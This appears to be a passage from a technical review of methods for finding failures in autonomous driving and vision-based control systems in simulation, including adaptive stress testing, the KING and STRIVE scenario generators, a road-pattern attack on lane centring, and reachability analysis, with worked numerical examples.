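Σᵢ 1{ρ(xᵢ) < εₖ} · [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ; θₖ)] · log q(xᵢ; θ)

The first factor is 1 for the points kept and 0 for the rest. The threshold εₖ changes each round so that a fixed share of the batch, often between 1% and 20%, falls below it. The ratio p/q corrects for sampling from q instead of p. A search can omit this ratio if the goal is only to find a failure. Without the ratio, if q is a normal distribution, its new mean and spread are those of the points kept.

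The car in the worked example fails whenever an obstacle comes into view less than 17 m ahead. A search could start with a normal distribution for this distance, with a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, and keep the worst 20% of each large batch.

| Round | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 10 m | 1.1% |
| 2 | 26 m | 4.7 m | 2.7% |
| 3 | 19.5 m | 2.2 m | 13% |
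| 4 | 16.4 m | 1.0 m | 72% |

With 100 runs in each round, this search would find about 89 failures in 400 runs, while random sampling from the starting distribution would find about 4. The search would not find its first failure any sooner, because random sampling finds one in about 93 runs, which is less than one round.

In the table, the standard deviation roughly halves each round, so the mean can never move more than about 26 m from its starting point. If stronger brakes moved the boundary from 17 m to 10 m, this simple version of the search would probably stall before reaching it. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this. A single normal distribution can also settle on one group of failures and miss another.

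Guided searches depend on a score that falls as the system gets closer to failing, and the robustness value doesn't always do this. Corso and colleagues give the example of a specification that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Its score at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). If the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 4,500 for any vertical distance up to 4,600 feet, so it can't guide the search toward a smaller vertical distance until the aircraft are much closer horizontally. Rescaling the two distances helps, but it requires knowing their ranges.

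If 1,000 independent random runs produce no failures, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided that the sampling distribution is realistic. The same result from a guided search gives no such limit, because the search doesn't sample its points independently from that distribution.

### Finding where detector errors matter

A search over scenes can spend most of its runs where the detector makes no difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, rule out these conditions first. They tested a simulated emergency braking system that approaches a stationary car from up to 60 m away at up to 40 mph. The method has five steps:

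1. Replace the image classifier with a perfect one, and map the starting speeds and distances at which the car avoids a collision. The car fails outside this set even with perfect vision.
2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, and draw the same map. Inside this second set, the car is safe even if the classifier misses every obstacle.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. What remains is the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on the classifier.
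4. Search for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong, using only distances in that region.
5. Run the full system with the real classifier on each candidate, to see whether the error causes a collision.

The first three steps need no images, so the search covers two numbers instead of millions of pixel values. For the fourth step, the researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They sampled 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to map where the classifier tends to fail. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, often missed cars in the middle of the road but recognised them within a lane. The map mispredicted AlexNet's output on 9% of 300 random test pictures and that of a newer network, Inception-v3, on 17%, so it could only suggest possible failures.

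The specification was that the car must never collide, so the robustness value equals the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle. This distance can be negative because the simulated car can pass through the obstacle.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value, obstacle missed | Robustness value, obstacle moved sideways and recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | not reported |
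| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | +9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | +12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | +7.40 | not reported |
| 25 mph | 45 m | +7.67 | not reported |
| 28 mph | 50 m | +9.93 | not reported |

In the second and third rows, moving the obstacle sideways was enough for AlexNet to recognise it and for the car to stop. The last three rows show candidates that were harmless in the full simulation.

All three harmful errors happened at least 40 m away, while an error at 4.88 m had no effect, because the system uses radar within 30 m and relies on the camera only beyond that. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues took their example of a harmless distant miss and a hazardous nearby one from this study, although in the study the distant errors were harmful and the nearby one was not. Seshia later called the nearby miss "a real hazard", but it is probably the same picture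 that had no effect in the full simulation.

Their example holds for a car that relies only on its camera, like the one in the worked example. If the car also has short-range radar, the camera's errors matter at longer distances. The first three steps identify which errors are dangerous, so no one has to guess.

The collisions are harder to explain. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop, so radar with a range of 30 m should give it enough time. In this system, detection by the camera triggers a warning stage before automatic braking, and missing that stage may delay the brakes, though the researchers don't say so. The results may depend as much on the controller's rules as on the classifier.

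The method also assumes that an always-wrong classifier is the worst case. A classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers could make a controller brake, release and brake again, and might cause a failure in conditions where the system would be safe with either an always-right or an always-wrong classifier. Searching only the region of uncertainty would miss this failure.

In a second study, the researchers skipped the two extreme versions and searched directly for the classifier's errors. The classifier, a neural network, had to recognise a cow on the road from camera images, and braking depended on it alone. The researchers varied the cow's position and angle and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they then tried in the simulator led to a collision.

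### The most likely path to a failure

The parameters described so far stay fixed during a run or follow a set pattern. Some failures instead depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who hesitates and then steps out. If the environment can do one of 10 things at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

Adaptive stress testing searches these sequences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the most reward. The learner here controls the environment, not the car. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out, the simulator then advances and returns how likely that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The usual reward has three parts:

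- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- −(α + β f(s)) when the run ends without one
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where x is the disturbance and s the current situation

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the total reward is highest for the most likely one. The constant α penalises runs without a failure. The optional term f(s) guides the search towards failures, for example by measuring how far apart the car and the pedestrian were at the end of the run.

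Suppose a run has ten steps. One path reaches a failure through ten mildly unusual disturbances, each with probability 0.5, so its log-probabilities add up to −6.9. Another reaches a failure through nine ordinary steps, each with probability 0.9, and one event with probability 0.0001, for a total of −10.2. The search correctly ranks the first path higher. A third path has ten ordinary steps and no failure, so it incurs a penalty α and scores −1.1 − α. If α is only 5, this path scores −6.1, which is higher than both failures, and the learner would be rewarded for avoiding failures. The penalty must therefore be large enough to rank such paths below the failures.

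The search commonly uses Monte Carlo tree search or deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences and spends more runs on the branches that have scored well. If the simulator doesn't expose its internal state, tree search can still work by storing and replaying the random seeds that produced each sequence. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the network found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently.

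*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the development team, and their results became part of the system's certification case. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and concluded that ACAS X would be considerably safer.

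Rewarding likely disturbances can also lead the search away from failures. If the reward doesn't increase as a failure gets closer, the learner may converge on ordinary behaviour and never find one. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, addressed this with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with few intermediate rewards. In simulated pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve, it found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

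A failure's estimated likelihood is only as realistic as the model of disturbances behind it. Even the most likely failure doesn't show how dangerous the system is overall, because many less likely failures may together be more probable.

### Estimating how often the system fails

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to sample conditions at their natural rates and count the failures, but rare failures require very many runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that will accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. A car that crashes at that rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 million miles without a crash, so the company would need about 300 million crash-free miles to be 95% confident that its car meets the limit.

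Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often and giving each failure less weight. The estimate from N runs is

P ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1{run i fails}

where q is the distribution that the tester samples from. Suppose the tester makes every dangerous condition 10,000 times as common as it is in reality. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, each failure counts as 1/10,000, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000. The cross-entropy method can supply q, which is why its update rule includes the ratio p/q. The risk is that q almost never samples some type of failure. The estimate will then usually be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the omission.

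Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones. It starts with a batch of random runs and keeps the 10% with the lowest robustness values. It copies these until the batch is back to its original size, changes each copy slightly, and repeats the process. If it takes five of these rounds to reach failure, the probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, although each round only requires an event with a probability of one in ten.

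Both the cross-entropy method and splitting use a graded score to recognise runs that came close to failing. Uesato and colleagues studied two agents whose runs were classed only as failures or non-failures, with no graded score. One agent drove a car on a simulated racetrack, where hitting a wall was a failure. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing, and a typical trained version fell about once in 110,000 runs. Training had taken about 300,000 runs, so collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken more runs than training did.

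The researchers used data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. They already had training records of each run's starting conditions, the version of the agent and whether it failed. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given start. To find a failure, they drew many starts at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

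| Task | Runs to find a failure, random starts | Runs to find a failure, predicted starts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These figures are medians over five agents for each task. The saving in time is smaller because the predictor also has to be trained. With that training included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

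The same predictor can help estimate the overall failure probability. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from start x, the researchers accept each randomly drawn start with probability √f(x) and divide the weight of any resulting failure by √f(x). A start with a predicted risk of 1% is then ten times as likely to be tested as one with a risk of 0.01%. Finally, they correct the estimate for the rejected starts.

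This method needed 750 driving runs to come within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. The researchers measured the true rates separately, using 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. The reductions in runs, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the probability requires accounting for every type of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first bad start.

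Better estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, and 36 never fell during plain testing, so they couldn't rank those 36 by that testing alone. With the predictor, they could pick a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among the 36.

The method relies on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. A simpler search, which replays the exact starts that caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, although that agent still fell from other starts. The predictor generalises to similar starts and avoided this problem in both tasks. But if training had removed all the old weaknesses and created a new one, the predictor would have had no examples of the new one and could have directed the search away from it.

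## How can a perturbation be optimised through the system's motion?

A black-box search gets only one score from each simulated run, so its next change is a guess. If an engineer has equations for part of the loop, such as how a car moves, they can use calculus to work out how each small change would affect the score. The search can then adjust hundreds of quantities at once, such as the steering and acceleration of several cars at every moment of a run.

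### The chain rule over time

Suppose another car drives straight ahead of the ego vehicle. At step t it has position p(t), speed v(t) and acceleration a(t), and each step lasts h seconds:

p(t+1) = p(t) + h·v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + h·a(t)

A change to a(t) alters the speed from the next step onwards, and the altered speed then adds to the position at every step after that. The effect on the position at a later step k is

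∂p(k)/∂a(t) = (k − t − 1) h²

If each step lasts a quarter of a second, reducing the car's acceleration by 1 m/s² during only the first step leaves it 4.9 m further back after 20 seconds. The same reduction two steps before the end leaves it only 6 cm further back.

The attacker wants the cars to meet. If e(k) is the position of the ego vehicle, the gap at step k is p(k) − e(k), and a simple cost C is the average gap over T steps. The chain rule gives

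dC/da(t) = (1/T) Σₖ [ ∂p(k)/∂a(t) − ∂e(k)/∂a(t) ]

The first term is the other car's own motion. The second is the ego vehicle's response. The other car's new position changes the camera image, which changes the network's output and in turn the braking and the ego vehicle's later positions. If the ego vehicle falls back by as much as the car ahead, the two terms cancel and the change does not bring the cars closer.

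The search moves every action slightly in the direction that lowers C, runs the simulation again and repeats. Real cars also steer, so researchers usually replace the straight-line equations with a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes the car doesn't slide sideways. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that this model is differentiable, so the chain rule can be applied through the whole sequence of positions.

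### Where the gradient fails

The example uses distance because a cost function that depends only on whether a collision happened has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The derivative is also zero when a physical limit applies. If the brakes are already fully on, a higher braking output from the network changes nothing.

Gradients can also become extremely large or small over many steps. In the straight-road formula, the influence of an early action grows only in proportion to time. But the ego vehicle's responses can compound, because each one changes the next image and so the next response. If every step multiplies a small change by 1.1, the change grows about 2,000-fold over 80 steps, and the search makes erratic jumps. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.02% of the change remains, which leaves the search with almost no information about the effects of early actions.

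Part of the gradient is often missing because ordinary graphics engines and rule-based planners don't provide derivatives. A search must either replace these components with smooth approximations or leave them out of the gradient.

### KING: keeping only the gradient through the motion

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, tested whether leaving them out works. Their method changes the throttle and steering of other cars, the adversaries, until one collides with the ego vehicle. With four adversaries and 80 steps, the search adjusts 640 numbers. Its cost has three parts:

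- the average distance between the ego vehicle and the adversary that stays closest to it
- a penalty when two adversaries come too close to each other
- a penalty when an adversary nears the edge of the road

KING keeps the direct path of the gradient, which runs through the bicycle model, and drops the indirect path, which runs through the image renderer and the driving network. In the straight-road example, it keeps ∂p(k)/∂a(t) and treats ∂e(k)/∂a(t) as zero. The ego vehicle still reacts in every simulated run, so the approximation affects which change the search tries next, but any collision the search finds did happen in the simulation with the driving network controlling the ego vehicle.

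The main experiment used 80 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one, two or four adversaries on each. The tested driver, AIM-BEV, is a policy trained by imitation learning to copy an expert driver. Its input is an accurate overhead map instead of camera images. A search succeeded if it caused a collision with the ego vehicle without any adversary leaving the road or hitting another adversary. Each search was limited to 180 seconds on one graphics processor.

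| Search method | Success rate | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path only | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| Gradient through both paths | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 1.73 |

CMA-ES, the best of the black-box methods, repeatedly adapts the distribution it samples from, much as the cross-entropy method does. KING beat it by 14 percentage points (about 20% in relative terms), but even random search caused a collision in two-thirds of the scenarios, so this driver was not hard to defeat. With four adversaries, KING reached a 50% success rate faster than CMA-ES (6.4 seconds against 9.4), but with one or two, CMA-ES was slightly faster.

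The full gradient did worse because each iteration took longer, which left time for fewer iterations. The indirect path may still carry useful information. Hanselmann and colleagues expect it to matter more as driving policies become harder to defeat, and adversarial training is meant to produce such policies.

KING also worked on TransFuser, a driving network that uses a camera and lidar, for which CARLA's renderer provides no gradient. With four adversaries, KING caused collisions in about 80% of scenarios. To check whether the scenarios were solvable, the researchers ran a rule-based expert with access to the true positions of all the cars. For both driving networks, the expert found no safe way through about 20% of the scenarios.

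They then fine-tuned AIM-BEV on the expert's driving in about 300 solvable scenarios, less a fifth held back for testing. The second test used 82 routes through busy junctions, with hand-written hazards that did not come from KING.

| Data for fine-tuning | Collisions, held-back KING scenarios | Collisions, hand-written hazards | Driving score, hand-written hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 86.7 |
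| Regular traffic only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 86.9 |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 90.2 |

The second row is an important control because the adversaries in the held-back scenarios repeat fixed movements, so a car that drives a little differently can miss them by luck. Extra training on regular traffic alone cut the collision rate from 100% to 57.1%, so the KING scenarios account only for the further drop to 28.6%.

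The hand-written hazards are better evidence of safer driving, because nobody had optimised them against the original AIM-BEV. On these routes, collisions fell from about 14 in 82 to about 7. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, but the table does not report variation between training runs. Training on KING scenarios alone gave the fewest collisions, but the car completed slightly less of its routes, so its driving score was lower than with the mixture.

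*ReGentS* (2024) applied this kind of optimisation to real-world settings, where it became unstable and produced some "unactionable" scenarios. *ReGentS* introduces changes to prevent both problems. The paper leaves open whether a scenario optimised against one planner would also defeat another.

### STRIVE: searching within a learned traffic model

A bicycle model rules out impossible movements, but it still allows a car to swerve across two lanes for no reason. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with STRIVE, a method that uses a neural network trained on recorded city traffic to generate plausible paths for all the cars in a scene. A short list of numbers, called a latent vector, determines each car's path. The network turns these vectors into accelerations, and a bicycle model turns the accelerations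 into positions. STRIVE searches over the latent vectors, so most small changes produce another plausible traffic scene.

The objective rewards closeness to the ego vehicle and, to keep the traffic realistic, penalises latent vectors that are improbable under the traffic model. A weighting focuses the closeness term on the car and the moment closest to a collision. The same weighting largely exempts that car from the realism penalty, because the recorded traffic contains no collisions and a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce.

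STRIVE treats the tested planner as a black box. It gives the ego vehicle a latent vector too, and keeps adjusting it to bring the traffic model's prediction closer to the path the planner drove. The gradient then passes through this prediction instead of the planner. For a rule-based planner that reacted to other cars, the predicted and actual positions differed by 1.23 m at the end of the search, about 30% of the car's length.

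After finding a collision, STRIVE keeps the other cars on their paths and searches for a plausible path on which the ego vehicle avoids them. If it finds none, it discards the scenario.

STRIVE started from recorded 8-second scenes and changed the last 6 seconds. The rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and in 27.4% of the scenes after the search. STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of these collisions. Processing a scene with ten cars took six to seven minutes.

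To measure the benefit of the traffic model, Rempe and colleagues also optimised a single car through a bicycle model alone, while the ego vehicle replayed its logged motion. Without the traffic model, the adversary accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²), and fewer of its scenarios had a solution (73.4% against 83.5%). They did not run the simpler method against the reactive planner, because estimating the missing gradient by trial and error would have taken several hours per scenario. KING later showed that a search can work without that part of the gradient.

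STRIVE counts a scenario as solvable if some car could drive a path that avoids the collision, even if the tested system could not. The rule-based planner couldn't change lanes, so it couldn't escape many head-on and rear collisions. For most of these scenarios, no parameter setting avoided the crash. The collisions were still useful because they showed that the planner needed a new function.

Retuning the planner's parameters on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenarios cut its collision rate from 68.6% to 51.4% on held-out generated scenarios, but raised it from 4.6% to 6.0% on ordinary ones. The researchers then gave the planner a second set of parameters for dangerous situations and trained a network to decide when to use it. This reduced the collision rate on the generated scenarios to 54.3% and kept the rate on ordinary ones at the original 4.6%.

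### Newer ways to keep the traffic plausible

The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* still calls the trade-off between validity and criticality the central challenge for these methods. The more strongly a search optimises for collisions, the more likely the other cars are to behave unrealistically.

Recent methods often restrict the search instead of adding a penalty. *SaFeR* (2026) uses a traffic model that builds each path from a sequence of short movements, and it resamples only among movements with a high probability under the model. *RCG* (2025) guides the choice of adversarial movements by their similarity to real crashes. It replaces the hand-written score in two earlier methods. One of these, CAT, selects among predicted paths and needs no gradient. Training on the RCG scenarios raised the success rate of driving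 agents by an average of 9.2% across seven tests.

*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) changes only the initial scene, not how the other cars behave. Its measure of danger has no derivative, so the paper trains the scene generator with reinforcement learning, using scores from simulated runs. *RiskFlow* (2026) focuses on producing dangerous closed-loop traffic more efficiently.

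### Making a car drift out of its lane

The methods above move other cars. An attacker can also alter what the camera sees, but the effect then has to build up over many frames. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. A network detects the lane lines, the software draws a desired path between them, and a controller calculates the steering. The attack is a printed pattern on the road surface.

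One perturbed frame barely moves the car, because OpenPilot, the driving software under attack, limits how fast the steering can change. Even if one frame led to a command to steer by 90°, the steering angle could change by at most 1.25° before the next frame, which shifts the car by up to 0.3 mm at 45 mph. To leave its lane on a highway, the car has to move 0.735 m sideways. An attack counted as successful only if this happened within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

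Errors in the same direction add up quickly, though. If the steering angle grows steadily and all the angles stay small, the car's heading changes with the square of time and its sideways position with the cube. Ten such frames therefore move the car roughly a thousand times as far sideways as one.

The natural objective is the sideways drift itself, but the steering calculation provides no usable gradient. Sato and colleagues use the shape of the desired path instead. If ρₜ is the path that the software draws at frame t, their objective is

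Σ over frames t, Σ over points d on the path, of the slope of ρₜ at d

plus a penalty for making the pattern too visible. Pushing this sum one way bends the path to the left, and the controller follows it. Pushing it the other way bends the path to the right.

Each frame must also show the road from wherever the attack has already moved the car. The method starts with images from one ordinary drive, uses a bicycle model to calculate where the altered steering would take the car, and shifts and rotates the next image to match. The bicycle model is used only to produce these images, and the gradient comes entirely from how the lane detector responds to their pixels. KING instead keeps the gradient through the motion and omits the one through perception.

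The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios from recorded drives, in about 0.9 seconds on average. The researchers compared it with a pattern that used the same path-bending objective but was optimised for a single frame, under random shifts and angles. With the largest pattern, the full attack succeeded in every scenario and the single-frame version in 50%. With the smallest, the full attack succeeded in 66% and the single-frame version in none.

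This comparison favours the full attack, because both versions were scored with the motion model used to create it. Independent support came from a separate driving simulator, where the attack made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

The researchers fed recorded false lane detections into the software of a real Toyota Camry. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. The test shows what happens after the lane detector fails, but the car never drove over a printed pattern. The software versions date from around 2019, so the success rates may not apply to current systems.

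### Working backwards from the failure

Reachability analysis calculates every starting state from which the system will fail, whereas a gradient search starts from one scene and finds one failure. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applies it to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing camera, and a simple controller steers the aircraft towards the centreline. The system fails if the aircraft gets 10 m or more from the centreline.

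Let x be the aircraft's state (its position on the runway and its heading), and let l(x) be 10 m minus its distance from the centreline. The value V(x) is the smallest l during a run that starts from x, which is the robustness value of "always stay within 10 m of the centreline" for that run. The states with V at or below zero form the backward reachable tube.

Simulating a full run from every state would be slow. In discrete steps, the shortcut is

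V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and V(x′, t + h)

where x′ is the state one step later. The calculation starts at the final moment, when V = l, and works backwards, so every step reuses the values already found for the next one. The simulator has to supply just one camera image for each state, which tells the researchers how the controller would steer there.

The reachability analysis used a grid of 101 values for each of the three state variables, or about a million states. It took 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. Random simulation was faster at finding a single subtle failure, taking 145 runs on average, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. Reachability analysis takes longer than that but maps the whole failure region.

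The camera images along the failing paths showed that, in one region, the network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it. With the marking covered in the image, the aircraft stayed on the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, so the aircraft was safer there than in the morning. From other starting states it was less safe at night, because the network couldn't detect the centreline.

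Chakraborty and Bansal also calculated the tube for a network that always estimates the position correctly. Even with this network, the aircraft leaves the runway from some states because it starts too close to the edge to turn away. Subtracting these states leaves the failures caused by vision errors. Dreossi and colleagues similarly compared a real classifier with a perfect one.

The grid is the main limitation. Its points are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, so the method can miss a failure region narrower than this spacing. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The same analysis took 6.5 days for an indoor robot with five variables. It found that the robot drove into a glass door and tried to pass through gaps that were too narrow.

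Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replace the grid with a neural network that learns V from about a million sampled states. This let them add the time of day and the cloud cover to the aircraft's three variables. The calculation took about 15 hours, against about 19 on a grid, and they expect a larger saving with more variables. They had to train a separate network for each of five runways, because training one for all five was unstable. A learned V can also be wrong between the samples, so a state outside the estimated tube isn't guaranteed to be safe.

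### Choosing an attack for each decision

Working backwards also helps an attacker who can interfere more than once. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the tested system as a set of modes, such as lane keeping, decelerating, parking and stopped. In each mode s, the attacker manipulates the input data to try to force an action a, and succeeds with probability α(s, a). If the attempt fails, the system behaves as usual. The chance of moving from s to another mode s′ is then

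α(s, a) · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α(s, a)) · (the normal chance of moving from s to s′)

The attacker earns a reward for reaching a target mode, and reaching it sooner is better. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. Solving it gives an attack policy, which lists the best action to attempt in each mode.

The easiest first manipulation may not give the attacker the best chance of reaching the final goal. Suppose the attacker wants a car in lane-keeping mode to stop. Making it decelerate works 90% of the time, but then bringing it to a full stop works 10% of the time. Making it start to park works 50% of the time, and stopping it from there works 80% of the time. If the attacker gets one try at each step, the first route succeeds 9% of the time and the second 40%.

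Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress. They illustrate it with three configurations of a self-driving car but report no experiment on a working system. The method requires a known set of modes and a success probability for every manipulation, and measuring those probabilities may be the hardest part. The model also assumes that a failed manipulation has no effect, although in practice it could cause a third action.

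### Access, cost and type of failure

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING, by Hanselmann and colleagues | A motion model and a policy to run | Up to 3 minutes per scenario | Collisions caused by other cars' movements |
| STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues | Recorded traffic and a planner to run | 6 to 7 minutes per ten-car scene | Collisions in more plausible traffic |
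| Lane-centring attack, by Sato and colleagues | The lane detector's internals, a motion model and one recorded drive | Many rounds of synthesised driving | Gradual drift caused by an altered road surface |
| Reachability, by Chakraborty and Bansal | A motion model, a simulator and a controller to run | 6.5 hours for three variables, 6.5 days for five | All failing start states, to the precision of the grid |
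| Attack policy, by Choi and colleagues | The system's modes and success probabilities | No cost reported | Sequences of manipulations that lead to a target mode |

The compute figures come from different tasks and hardware, so they indicate only rough scale. For a system with few state variables, such as a taxiing aircraft, reachability analysis gives the most complete answer. It becomes impractical in traffic, where four other cars add 16 variables if each has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. A gradient search can handle such a scene because it doesn't have to cover every combination of values, but it may miss a collision.

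## When does a failure found in simulation count as a real hazard?

A search that rewards collisions will exploit anything that causes one, including impossible movements and simulator errors. Before treating a simulated failure as a hazard, engineers can check whether the conditions could arise or someone could create them, whether the tested system could have prevented the failure, and whether the same test also fails outside the simulator. A failure can pass one check and not another. For example, a truck could plausibly drop its load directly in front of a car, but the car may be unable to avoid a crash.

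### Could the conditions occur?

For traffic, the usual measure is the probability that a learned model assigns to a movement. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, describe a platform that chooses the path of one hostile car this way. A prediction network trained on recorded traffic proposes 32 paths, each with a probability p, and the platform picks the path with the highest score:

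score = p · c^w₁ · e^(−w₂J)

Here c is larger when the path would hit the ego vehicle sooner, J measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If the first collision comes at time step t, then c = γ^(t−1), where γ is between 0 and 1.

A lower γ makes the search give up more plausibility for an earlier crash. Suppose one path has a probability of 20% and collides at step 20, while an equally smooth path has a probability of 2% and collides at step 3. With w₁ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the likelier path scores higher, at 0.027 against 0.016. With γ = 0.8, it scores lower, at 0.003 against 0.013. The score only ranks the candidates against each other, so the top-scoring path may still be one that drivers almost never take.

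Tyre grip rules out other movements. A car that turns with radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and tyres on a dry road can supply roughly 8 m/s². At 13.4 m/s, the tightest possible turn has a radius of about 22 m. The kinematic bicycle model doesn't include this limit. With 2.7 m between the axles and the front wheels turned by 30°, it gives a radius of 4.7 m at any speed, which at 13.4 m/s would require nearly five times the available grip. A search that uses the model needs a separate cap on sideways acceleration.

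The cap is useful only if the simulator calculates acceleration correctly. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulator with a real test vehicle. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. The manoeuvres were extreme, so the error in ordinary driving may be smaller.

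Printed patterns need a different check. Printers cannot produce every colour that a screen can, so an attacker may penalise each pixel by how far its colour is from the nearest printable one. Fine detail also disappears with distance. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide spans 30 pixels at 25 m, so each pixel covers 2.5 cm of the sign and the camera blurs anything finer. The most direct test is to print the pattern and film it, as Wang and colleagues did with their stop signs.

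### Could the system have avoided the failure?

Whether a scenario is solvable depends on the specification, the starting state and the actions available to the tested system. In the worked example, the ego vehicle travels at 13.4 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 15 m to stop. If another car cuts in 8 m ahead, the ego vehicle may still be able to avoid a crash, because the other car is usually moving too.

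If the other car keeps a constant speed u, the gap shrinks by (13.4 − u)² / (2 × 6) before the speeds match. If it brakes to a stop as hard as the ego vehicle does, the gap shrinks by (13.4² − u²) / (2 × 6).

| What the other car does after cutting in | Smallest gap if the ego vehicle brakes at once | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 10 m/s | 7.0 m | +5.0 |
| Brakes from 10 m/s to a stop at 6 m/s² | 1.4 m | −0.6 |
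| Stands still across the lane | 0 m, hit at about 9 m/s | −2 |

The first scenario is easy to solve. In the second, braking can prevent a collision but can't maintain a 2 m gap, so whether braking solves it depends on which of these the specification requires. If the brakes took an extra half second to act, the second scenario would end in a crash.

Steering could also help. Moving 2 m sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, during which the car covers 11 m. This is too far for the third scenario, but if the stationary car were 12 m ahead, a system could avoid it by steering into a free lane, though not by braking alone.

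Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on when the scenario starts. Suppose the other car signals one second before it pulls out. If the ego vehicle uses that second to slow to 9 m/s, its stopping distance falls below 7 m and it no longer hits the stationary car. A tester would therefore call the crash unavoidable if the scenario started when the car pulled out, but avoidable if it started a second earlier.

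After the search has found a crash, checks like those in KING and STRIVE look for a way to avoid it. However, a solver that knows the true position of every object, like KING's expert driver, may avoid the crash even when the tested system could not have seen the danger in time.

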